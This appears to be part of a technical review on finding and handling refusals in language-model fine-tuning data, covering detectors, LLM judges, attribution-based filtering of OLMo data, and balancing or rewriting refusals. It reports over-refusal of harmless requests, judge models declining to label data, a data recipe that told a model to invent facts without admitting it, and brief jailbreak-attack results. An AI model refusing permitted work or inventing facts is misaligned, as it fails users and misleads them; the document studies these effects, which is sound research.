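Newer moderation models still misclassify some replies. *GuardReasoner* (2025) introduced a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label. On refusal detection, its largest version has F1 scores of 94% on replies to XSTest and 89% on WildGuard's test set, compared with 64% and 54% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared seven detectors on 2,250 human-labelled replies to XSTest, and GuardReasoner matched the labels most closely, with a recall of 95.9% and a false alarm rate of 5.8%. Two human annotators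 agreed on 97.9% of the same replies.

At those rates, GuardReasoner would flag 1,918 refusals and about 5,700 ordinary replies in the 100,000-entry example, a precision of 25%. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on everyday data, because XSTest consists of borderline prompts that often draw warnings and partial answers.

Classifiers also tend to perform worse on long texts and on languages other than English. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two detectors on the same replies in ten African languages. The baseline detector found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of these languages, while the paper's own detector found more. The paper attributes part of the difference to length, since its detector accepts longer inputs before truncating them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) suggests training a separate classifier for an application whose refusals follow their own patterns.

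### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the request, the reply and a written definition of refusal, and returns a label. This is the most flexible method, because the definition can cover cases that a list or a small classifier misses. For example, Maskey and colleagues used a prompt with a separate label, "indirect refusal", for a reply that suggests alternatives without answering the question.

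Glass and Miron's codebook for human annotators shows how detailed a definition of noncompliance must be. A wrong answer counts as compliance if it attempts the task, and so does a warning followed by an answer. Sending the user to a professional without answering counts as noncompliance. A reply of "Not enough information" is compliance if the request offers it as a multiple-choice option, and noncompliance otherwise. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a third label, "ambiguous", for a reply that only asks for the missing text.

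The judge should usually read the request as well as the reply. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a judge to find cases where a model had refused to edit a text, but showed it only the model's output. Without the request, the judge could mislabel a correctly edited rejection letter as a refusal.

A judge model's label for the same entry can change from one run to the next. Glass and Miron ran their judge, LongCat-2.0, five times on every entry. Each pass flagged between 2.7% and 3.2% of the corpus, but only 1.28% was flagged in all five, so more than half of the flags from any one pass were missing from at least one other.

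Requiring unanimity gave reliable labels but missed many cases. People agreed with 130 of 150 unanimous noncompliance labels (86.7% precision), but they also found noncompliance in 4 of 150 entries that the judge had unanimously labeled compliant. Glass and Miron point out that four cases are too few for a good estimate, but the same rate across the whole corpus would mean about 107,000 missed entries, twice as many as the judge flagged unanimously. Entries with split votes contain more, since people labeled 55% of replies noncompliant even where only one pass in five had flagged them. The true share in OpenOrca could therefore be several times 1.28%.

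*AI-Mediated Communication* describes using the opposite voting rule, asking the judge twice and counting a refusal if either answer was yes. This finds more refusals than requiring unanimity but also raises more false alarms. Unanimity is safer for deleting entries, because each false alarm then removes a good example. A developer who wants as few refusals as possible to remain would prefer the looser rule.

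The definition can matter more than the choice of judge. Glass and Miron gave their prompt to a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which flagged only 19.5% of the entries that LongCat-2.0 had flagged unanimously. Most of the disputed replies stated that the input did not support an answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* used the same DeepSeek model with a much narrower question, whether the reply contains a sentence in which the assistant itself declines. On 250 replies, six passes by three models from different developers, including DeepSeek's, gave the same label 98% of the time. The two studies also used different data, but a question about one visible feature of the text is easier to answer consistently. The narrower definition excludes deflections and includes refusal statements even when the full answer follows.

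Small judge models are especially prone to mistaking hedged answers for refusals. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and used a judge with 4 billion parameters to find refusals. Three people then read 500 replies that the judge had labeled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer. Typically, the model said it had no specific data, then gave an estimate on the survey's scale. Most of the effect of these errors on the study's results came from two models that gave long, rambling replies.

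People often disagree about partial refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports agreement of 97% for refusals, 79% for compliance and 49% for partial refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges matched the human majority on 45 of 50 replies. The panel wrongly called the other five refusals, and the three human annotators had split on all five. A dataset owner who treats partial answers as refusals should therefore expect noisy labels from both people and models.

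Judges handle languages other than English better than phrase lists do, but not all equally well. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers of several Indian languages each checked 320 of a judge's labels. Agreement, corrected for chance so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, was between 0.85 and 0.91 for most languages but only 0.56 for Telugu. Four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so a few difficult requests can distort an average.

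A judge model may also refuse to label the data. Si and colleagues avoided relying on one for this reason, and von Recum and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 because it often declined to classify refusals. Glass and Miron told the judge in their prompt that it was labelling ordinary training data and that this was not a safety evaluation.

Cost is the main reason not to use a judge for everything. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) reports a cost of $5.07 for 2,000 judgements by GPT-5. At that price, judging the 2.15 million instruct examples of Olmo 3 once would cost about $5,500. A developer can avoid most of this cost by running a cheap detector first and sending only the flagged entries to the judge. In the example with 100,000 entries, judging the 3,860 flagged entries would cost about $10.

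This arrangement cannot recover the 100 refusals that the first detector missed. They are also hard to find by sampling, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged entries would contain only about one. Sampling each source separately helps if refusals are concentrated in some sources. In OpenOrca, the judge's votes were unanimous for noncompliance on 2.06% of entries in a collection of reading-comprehension tasks and 0.14% in one of step-by-step reasoning.

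### Sorting refusals by reason

Once a detector has found the refusals, a developer may want to treat "I can't view images" differently from a refusal to write malware. Von Recum and colleagues' taxonomy was built for this purpose. Its 16 numbered categories include one for replies that don't refuse and one for an exception, leaving 14 reasons for refusing:

| Family | Category | Example of a request |
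|---|---|---|
| – | Not a refusal | Any request that the reply fulfils |
| Should not | Chain of command | Solve the problem for me (the operator allows only hints) |
| Should not | Legal compliance | Give tips for shoplifting |
| Should not | Information hazards | Explain how to create a dangerous virus |
| Should not | Intellectual property | Give the lyrics of a song |
| Should not | Privacy | Find the mayor's personal phone number |
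| Should not | Not safe for work | Write an explicit story |
| Exception | Transform tasks | Translate a question about buying cannabis |
| Cannot | Modalities | Draw a cat |
| Cannot | Skill level | Multiply 987,654 by 123,456 |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | Name the winner of a recent championship |
| Cannot | Unknown information | Give the size of one of John F. Kennedy's toes |
| Cannot | Training data limits | Give the exact model number of a laptop |
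| Cannot | Missing context | Find the nearest restaurant |
| Cannot | Missing identity | Name your favourite colour |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | Name the Pope of Maxvorstadt, a district of Munich |

GPT-4o suggested categories for the 8,650 collected entries, and one of eight annotators checked each suggestion. After this check, about 72% of the entries had one category and 26% had two. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes may remain, because the annotators started from its suggestions and earned credit for finished entries.

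Four people also labelled 501 entries independently, without any suggestions. Von Recum and colleagues measured how well each person agreed with the majority using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*_o is the observed disagreement and *D*_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The four scores were 0.50, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.61, below the 0.67 that the paper treats as sufficient. All four annotators chose the same single category for only 27% of entries, and for 10% they used four or more different categories between them. The authors had deliberately picked unusual entries, which lowers agreement. Many refusals also gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request.

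Agreement can be much higher with a different taxonomy and different replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an LLM judge matched the agreed human label in 95 of 100 cases on whether a reply complied, and in 72 of 77 on the reason for refusing.

Von Recum and colleagues trained two classifiers to assign the reasons. Public data contained too few examples of some categories, so they generated 8,000 artificial refusals for each of 13 categories, leaving out chain of command. One classifier fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018. The other applied logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to embeddings from a model with 7 billion parameters. Both assume that the reply is a refusal, so they can only be used after a detector. The table shows how often each system's single choice matched the human majority:

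| System | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 52.5% |
| Mistral Large | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% |
| Command R+ | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0% |

Guessing would match about 6% or 8% of the time, depending on the number of categories. The embedding classifier beat Mistral Large by two entries out of 501, so the two performed about equally well. By a looser measure, the embedding classifier agreed with at least one of the four people on a category in 78% of cases.

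Von Recum and colleagues estimate that 1,000 classifications cost $0.005 with the embedding classifier and about $10 with GPT-4o, using a long prompt that includes an example of each category. At those rates, sorting a million refusals would cost $5 with the classifier and about $10,000 with GPT-4o. These are 2024 models and prices, and current judges are probably more accurate. Even so, a classifier that disagrees with the human majority on nearly half of such entries is better suited to giving a rough overview of a dataset than to deciding what to do with a single example.

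### Judging the request as well as the reply

Finding a refusal and naming its reason still leaves open whether the model should have refused. Von Recum and colleagues write the two questions as separate functions of the operator's instructions *S*, the user's input *I* and the reply *O*:

$$r(S, I, O) \in \{0,1\} \qquad\qquad \hat r(S, I) \in \{0,1\}$$

The function *r* is 1 if the reply is a refusal. The function *r̂* is 1 if the request should be refused, regardless of the reply.

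Recent moderation models can label in one pass whether a request is harmful and whether the reply refuses it. WildGuard labels both, along with whether the reply is harmful, and *Safety for Whom?* describes using it to construct training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* is prompted for the same three labels. Dataset builders can then flag refusals of harmless requests as possible false refusals, and answers to harmful requests as possible harmful compliance.

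Judging whether each request is harmful does little to correct the detector's false alarms. Suppose that half of the 2,000 refusals in the earlier example are unjustified, and that a judge classifies 90% of all requests correctly as harmful or harmless. Of the 1,900 refusals that the detector found, 855 would correctly count as unjustified and 95 would wrongly count as unjustified. But the detector also flagged 1,960 ordinary replies, which mostly answer harmless requests, so about 1,764 of them would count as unjustified refusals too. Only 32% of the resulting list would really be unjustified refusals. Checking the flagged replies again before judging the requests would remove most of these errors.

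Detecting a false "cannot" refusal requires checking whether its stated reason is true. A safety model, which judges only whether the request is harmful, would count "No input was provided" as a false refusal even when the user forgot to paste the text. For "I don't know", the check is to test whether the student model knows the answer, as R-Tuning does.

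## What happens when refusals are removed

The simplest way to handle refusals in a fine-tuning set is to delete those entries and train on the rest. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the developer Eric Hartford described doing this for WizardLM, an open chat model whose training replies, including refusals, came from ChatGPT. Hartford argued that a model trained on such replies learns when to refuse as well as how to word a refusal. In one entry, the user asks for help hiding "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotes about success, as a spy might. The target reply is a refusal to assist with espionage, so a model trained on it learns to refuse a word puzzle.

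Hartford removed as many refusals and biased answers as possible, then repeated the original training on the remaining data. Hartford wanted a model without inherited rules so that developers could add their own, but didn't object to refusals in public chatbots. The result was "much more compliant", but Hartford published no refusal rates for the models trained with and without the filter. Because the filter also removed answers Hartford considered biased, a measured difference would not have been due to removing refusals alone. *The Poison of Alignment* later tested a similar filter by comparing benchmark scores rather than refusal rates.

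### The OLMo filtering study

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, published a more careful test, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They started from the pre-SFT version of Ai2's OLMo 3 7B. Ai2 had already trained it on general text and then, in a stage called mid-training, on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning.

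Testing many filters means retraining the model many times, so Rosser and Lee used a scaled-down version of Ai2's fine-tuning. They dropped examples longer than 8,192 tokens from the reasoning data, then drew a 1% sample of about 25,000 examples that preserved the share of each category. They left the original weights fixed and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. This was enough to teach the model the basic format, as the share of replies with a single clean break between thinking and answer rose from 35% to 98%.

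They then chose seven behaviours that differed between the model before and after SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

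For each behaviour they wrote 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's replies. They ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to promote the behaviour, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained from the same starting model. For comparison, they also deleted equal numbers of examples at random.

### How the examples were ranked

Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples produced a behaviour. Rosser and Lee used four kinds. In the simplest, an LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash) scored each example from −5 to 5. Its prompt told it to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the reply that could encourage the behaviour indirectly.

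The probe works on activations. For each behaviour, a larger OLMo model wrote replies that strongly showed it and replies that strongly lacked it. A logistic regression then learned a list of weights **w** that separates the activations of the two groups. The score of a training example *x* is

$$s(x) = \hat{\mathbf w}^{\top}\bigl(\mathbf h(x) - \boldsymbol\mu\bigr), \qquad \hat{\mathbf w} = \frac{\mathbf w}{\lVert \mathbf w\rVert_2}$$

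Here **h**(*x*) is the average activation over the example, and **μ** is the average over all training examples. The score measures how far **h**(*x*) lies from **μ** in the direction of the behaviour.

The third method adapts an idea from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) and looks at how fine-tuning changes activations. Let **h**₀ be the activations before fine-tuning and **h**₁ those after it. For *K* questions that bring out the behaviour, *q*₁ to *q*_K, the average change is

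$$\mathbf v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mathbf h_1(q_k) - \mathbf h_0(q_k)\bigr), \qquad s_{\text{act}}(x) = \hat{\mathbf v}^{\top}\bigl(\mathbf h_1(x) - \mathbf h_0(x)\bigr)$$

A training example gets a high score if fine-tuning moved its activations in the same direction as those of the questions.

The fourth method, EKFAC, estimates an influence function, which predicts what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, let *f* measure the behaviour, for instance the average log-probability of a set of refusals. The influence of an example *z* is

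$$\mathcal I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(z,\theta)$$

A positive value predicts that more weight on *z* would strengthen the behaviour. Without *H*, the formula would only compare two gradients, much like the factor 𝒦 in Ren and Sutherland's framework. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the contribution of directions in which moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

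For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EKFAC approximates it using two much smaller matrices for each layer, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the curvature along each direction. The calculation still took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs. Across several behaviours, the judge cost even more and the probes cost much less.

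### A control with known bad examples

Before drawing conclusions from a failed filter, one has to know that the ranking methods can work. Rosser and Lee therefore mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete:

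| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation change | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge found nearly all the bad data, and deleting it removed the problem. The probe missed 1,417 risky examples but came close to the same result. EKFAC deleted more risky examples than the activation method, yet the model trained on its filtered data gave twice as many misaligned answers. So the number of bad examples a filter finds doesn't fully predict how well it works.

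This control was much easier than the real task because half of the examples were bad, they all came from one source, and each method could delete exactly as many examples as there were bad ones.

### Refusal fell while other behaviours persisted

On the OLMo data, deleting the top 10% of examples generally reduced six of the seven behaviours no more than deleting random examples did. Even deleting 25% left most of each behaviour in place. The apparent exception, the probe for ethical frameworks, was probably due to a failed training run, because the model retrained after that filter scored like the model before fine-tuning on every other behaviour too. For one behaviour, presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee deleted progressively more examples in the judge's order, and the behaviour declined no faster than with random deletion.

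Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but deleting 10% of the data, chosen by any of the methods, didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

Filtering clearly reduced only refusal, and it worked best when the judge or the probe chose which examples to remove. Two further tests support the view that the flagged examples caused the refusals in this setup. Rosser and Lee first trained the starting model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Refusal did not increase at all, while most of the other behaviours still appeared, though formatting and validating feelings were weaker. They then took the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusals returned, and were more common than in the model trained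 without the top 10%.

Part of the difference may be that refusals are few and easy to recognise. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and compared the original replies with new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 210 prompts drew a refusal from either source. At that rate, a filter that deletes 10% of the data removes almost five times as many examples as there are refusals, so it could remove them all.

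In the same work, Google DeepMind suggests that other behaviours survive the removal of their clearest examples because the model still learns them from related behaviour in the remaining replies. When the researchers trained a Gemini base model on Gemini's replies, its own replies often expressed doubt that the year was really 2026. Deleting the 734 prompts whose replies mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and using Olmo's original replies removed most of the doubt. When refusals are deleted, the remaining replies are almost all answers, which train the model to answer rather than refuse.

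That reasoning does not explain every case. Rosser and Lee also removed the bold markers from the training examples, but the retrained model used bold text as often as before.

### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee suggest that SFT teaches some behaviours and only elicits others. On this view, mid-training had already given the model a chatbot character that uses bold text and presents both sides. Almost any assistant data, even coding problems, would then bring out the whole character, so no small set of examples would be responsible for any one habit.

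One test of this was to start the pre-SFT model's thinking with "Okay, ", a common opening in its mid-training data. This brought it closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours, but did not increase refusals. Another test was to cut off replies from Ai2's released model just before a behaviour appeared and have both models continue them. The pre-SFT model also showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validating feelings, so those two seem to be taught.

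The explanation doesn't fully predict what a filter can remove, since validating feelings also appears to be taught but survived filtering. Filtering worked somewhat better on that behaviour when Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training. This fits their view that mid-training matters, but they did not repeat the refusal experiment from that checkpoint. They describe the explanation as a hypothesis that needs further work. Even if refusal is taught, the model may have refused some requests before, since some base models already refuse some harmful requests.

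The study tested one small model, trained with an adapter instead of in full, on 1% of the data. The fine-tuned model remained a weak assistant, with only 49% of its replies scoring above zero on a test of whether they were usable answers in the assistant's role, compared with 98% for Ai2's released model. The refusal questions concerned potentially harmful requests, so a lower score includes the loss of justified refusals. The experiment shows that deleting refusals from the training data can make a model refuse less, but it doesn't show that the model gets better at deciding when to refuse.

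### Filters that leave refusal intact

Luo and colleagues got a different result with OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned it on 64,000 examples from the *Tulu 3* data, then repeated the training without the 1,600 examples that EKFAC ranked as most helpful to safety refusals. The table gives scores on five safety tests, where higher means safer:

| Test | Nothing deleted | Top-ranked examples deleted | Random examples deleted |
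|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 84.1% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful part | 79.2% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| WildGuard | 93.7% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| TrustLLM jailbreaks | 76.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Do Anything Now | 69.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% |

On all five tests, deleting examples by rank lowered safety less than deleting them at random. This suggests that the ranking did not identify the examples on which refusal depends.

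The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of the data instead of 10% or 25%, and they used EKFAC, the weakest method in Rosser and Lee's control. The data Luo and colleagues used also contained many refusals. CoCoNot supplies about 11,000 of the 940,000 examples in the *Tulu 3* mix, or roughly 750 in a sample of 64,000, and the mix has two larger safety collections. Deleting 1,600 examples, not all of them refusals, probably left many refusals for the model to learn from.

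An incomplete filter can also leave enough refusals to teach the model to refuse. In the earlier example of 2,000 refusals among 100,000 entries, a phrase list with 36% recall would leave 1,280, or 1.3% of the data. That is close to the 1.5% that prevented most harmful replies when Lu and colleagues repeated the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* recipe.

Later training can also undo the effect of an SFT filter. *Olmo 3* reports that its 32B reasoning model refused 17.6% of adversarial harmful prompts after SFT and 17.5% after preference training, but 71.7% in its final version, 3.1. Over the same stages, the share of harmless adversarial prompts it answered fell from 99.2% to 92.3%.

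Preference data can also make a model refuse less. Goodfire found that OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after preference training when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire used a probe to rank the 378,000 preference pairs. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected reply refused. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, with no loss on XSTest. Ranking with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an LLM judge. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire had traced part of a similar loss of refusals to individual examples in the newer Dolci preference data.

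### What removal costs

Filtering refusals out of training data can end justified refusals as well as false ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measured both effects on a full-sized dataset. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Tulu2Mix, an earlier Ai2 collection, and again on a version of about 300,000 examples with refusals removed by keyword. It removed them because some replies to harmful requests contained a refusal followed by compliance, which teaches no consistent policy. The cleaned set was meant as a starting point for adding better safety data.

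| Measure | With refusals | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 83.0% | 79.5% |
| HarmBench requests answered | 20.8% | 59.1% |
| Toxic replies on ToxiGen | 3.3% | 65.9% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval (general requests) | 72.7% | 75.9% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.87 | 5.84 |

The model refused three fewer of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, but gave 61 more harmful answers to the 159 HarmBench requests. Toxic replies increased even more on ToxiGen, which tests for hateful statements about groups of people. General helpfulness improved slightly on one test but not on the other.

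The trade-off looks so poor partly because there was little false refusal to remove. Removing refusals would help more in a dataset with many refusals of harmless requests, such as word puzzles. The model trained on the cleaned data still refused four fifths of XSTest's unsafe prompts, perhaps because the keyword search missed many refusals or because the base model already tended to refuse such requests.

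Narrower deletions can do much less harm. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied about 250 CoCoNot entries that correct false claims about inventions, for example in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. A model trained on the *Tulu 3* data also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained on fewer of these entries rejected fewer true claims, and leaving out the rest of CoCoNot lowered the rate further. Every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

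The justified corrections probably survived because the model had already learned who invented what. Policy-based refusals don't follow from facts in this way, since learning how to make a poison doesn't determine whether a model should explain it. That may be why deletion did so little damage here but so much on HarmBench.

Murray and colleagues also built a tool, TURF, for tracing such failures. It searches for training replies that resemble the bad reply, then for features common to the requests that prompted them. A developer can examine the resulting pattern, such as a question format, before deciding what to delete.

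*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) also applies attribution to single examples. It examined 200 training pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones. The researchers took one training step on each pair and estimated how it changed a simple linear model that predicts refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 75 features of its activations. Some pairs mainly affected features they were not meant to affect, and retraining without these pairs raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all 200. The linear model is only a rough guide to which pairs to delete, however, because on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts it correctly predicted whether Llama would refuse 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%.

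## Rewriting, balancing and labelling refusals

Deleting refusals removes the justified ones along with the false ones, and in *WildTeaming at Scale* it nearly tripled harmful compliance. Developers who want to keep the effect of safety training have other options. They can balance the refusals with answered requests that look similar, rewrite them as more useful replies, or label them so that they can adjust the refusal rate later. Some invented entries about car theft show what each method does to the data:

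| Method | Request | Target reply before | Target reply after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | How do I steal a car with keyless entry? | I can't help with stealing a car. | Unchanged |
| Balancing | How do I stop people stealing my car? It has keyless entry. | (No such entry) | Keep the key in a pouch that blocks its signal, and fit a steering lock. |
| Rewriting | How do thieves steal cars with keyless entry? | I can't help with that. | They often relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car. A signal-blocking pouch prevents this. I won't describe the equipment. |
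| Labelling | How do I steal a car with keyless entry? | I can't help with stealing a car. | (Marker for a safety refusal) I can't help with stealing a car. |

### Balancing with harmless look-alikes

Training a model on answered requests that share their wording with refused ones discourages it from refusing on that wording alone. To build such a look-alike, a developer takes a harmful request and changes its purpose or object until it is harmless, keeping as much of the wording as possible. The developer then checks the new request and writes a full answer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found that look-alikes made from the harmful requests themselves worked far better than unrelated examples. The contrastive refinement of Lu and colleagues and the gradient projection of Chen and colleagues also need look-alikes.

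CoCoNot (2024) was an early training set of this kind. Its refusals cover unsafe requests, incomplete ones, questions without a definite answer, tasks the model can't perform, and requests that treat the model as a person. *Refusal Tokens* measured the effect of its contrast examples by training the base model Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, with and without parts of CoCoNot:

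| Added to UltraChat | Look-alikes refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 55.2% |
| About 10,000 refusals | 31.8% | 99.2% |
| The refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples | 18.2% | 99.2% |

One contrast example for every ten refusals undid nearly half of the increase in false refusals, at no cost in safety on this test.

In a second experiment, the refusals were responses to questions about current events, and the contrast examples were dated questions about events between 1990 and 2020. Without contrast examples, 200 refusals added to the Alpaca data were enough to make the model refuse more quiz questions from TriviaQA. Adding one contrast example per refusal limited this increase.

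The recipe may reduce refusals, but it also trains the model to invent facts. To avoid summarising copyrighted news articles, the researchers told the model that wrote the contrast answers to make up information if necessary and not to admit it.

### How FalseReject generates its prompts

Writing look-alikes by hand is slow, and current models already answer most of the older ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore had language models write the prompts for FalseReject:

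1. Llama 3.1 405B lists the people, places, objects and concepts in a toxic prompt from an existing safety dataset. It makes several lists, and a vote among them picks the best.
2. A generator model uses the toxic prompt and the list to write a new prompt that looks dangerous but is harmless.
3. A discriminator model judges whether the new prompt is really unsafe and gives its reasons.
4. Four other models try to answer the prompt. If none of them refuses, the generator tries again with the discriminator's reasons in view.
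5. If at least one refuses, an orchestrator model decides whether the prompt is both harmless and alarming enough to keep.

One round takes up to seven model calls, not counting the first step. Zhang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and balanced the prompts across 44 categories. Five categories cover hate speech, 19 cover crimes and other wrongs, 15 cover potentially inappropriate topics such as conspiracy theories, and five cover medical, legal and other advice that a model may not be qualified to give.

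The result was about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts. Human annotators screened the test prompts, while the training prompts seem to depend on the models' judgement. The discriminator had instructions to lean towards "safe" in ambiguous cases. One of the examples given to the generator is a request for the most lethal pressure points in the human body, which some developers would not want a model to answer in full.

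Each target reply in FalseReject first separates the safe and unsafe readings of the request. It then answers the safe reading in detail, explains the risk in the unsafe one, and closes with a short summary and a caution. If someone asks how to terminate every living process without a trace, the reply would explain how to stop computer processes and say that the model won't help harm anyone. FalseReject therefore balances the data with replies much like those that rewriting produces. The replies come in two versions, one written by an ordinary chat model and one by DeepSeek R1 for training reasoning models.

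### What training on FalseReject changed

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 12,000 ordinary examples and 1,300 from FalseReject, roughly a 90:10 mix. For comparison, they trained the same models on the ordinary examples alone. For the non-reasoning models these came from the *Tulu 3* data, which already contains refusals. The table gives the share of acceptable replies without and with FalseReject for four of the models:

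| Model | FalseReject test (harmless) | OR-Bench, hard part (harmless) | SORRY-Bench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 70% → 96% | 56% → 70% | 90% → 93% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 66% → 97% | 56% → 70% | 94% → 94% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 66% → 99% | 53% → 77% | 92% → 95% |
| Llama-3 8B | 57% → 99% | 45% → 65% | 95% → 96% |

The fifth model, Gemma-2 2B, rose from 70% to 99% on the FalseReject test. The two smallest models have identical OR-Bench figures to two decimal places, so one pair is probably a copying error. The gains on OR-Bench are smaller than those on FalseReject's own test. OR-Bench is not fully independent either, because it and SORRY-Bench were among the datasets that supplied the toxic prompts in step 1.

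FalseReject changed the reasoning models differently. Llama-3 8B trained only on OpenThoughts, a set of worked reasoning examples, refused few harmless prompts but gave acceptable replies to only 33% of the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench. Adding FalseReject to the training data raised this to 98%, although its prompts were all meant to be harmless and its replies were written to avoid refusing outright. Those replies contained warnings, and the model seems to have learned from them to look for an unsafe reading of a prompt and to withhold help when it found one.

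The scoring favours this style of reply. It accepts full answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful ones, and safe partial answers to either, so a model that gave only safe partial answers would score 100% on both kinds of prompt. The results show that flat refusals of harmless prompts became rare, but they do not measure how often users received a complete answer.

The models' other abilities barely changed after training on FalseReject, with no MMLU score moving by more than 2.2 points. Attacks that automatically search for prompts to get past a model's refusals succeeded slightly less often, though one still worked on Qwen-2.5 7B 84.5% of the time.

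### Rewriting refusals as safe completions

Balancing leaves the original refusals in the data, whereas rewriting replaces a flat refusal with the safe part of an answer and a statement of what is withheld. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5.

Some researchers argue that refusal training makes a model depend too much on what the user seems to intend. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave a full answer to a terse technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It refused when the question began by asking how to light the compound, although both versions asked for the same details.

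OpenAI produces the fine-tuning examples as follows:

1. It adds its safety policy for the relevant topic to a request, with an instruction to choose a direct answer, a safe completion or a refusal with alternatives. A safe completion gives general guidance without operational detail.
2. A reasoning model writes its thoughts and a reply.
3. A judge model that can read the policy discards unsafe replies.
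4. OpenAI stores the original request without the policy, so the new model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

Reinforcement learning follows. For each reply, one model scores safety *s* and another scores helpfulness *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a general overview scores 1 and 0.6, and full instructions for something dangerous score 0 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so training favours the overview. The SFT loss can't represent this preference. Yuan and colleagues describe the reward as their main change, so their results don't show what rewriting the SFT data would achieve on its own.

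They tested the method in two ways. A controlled comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training, and a second comparison set o3 against GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. Three to five people judged each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
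| Controlled, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

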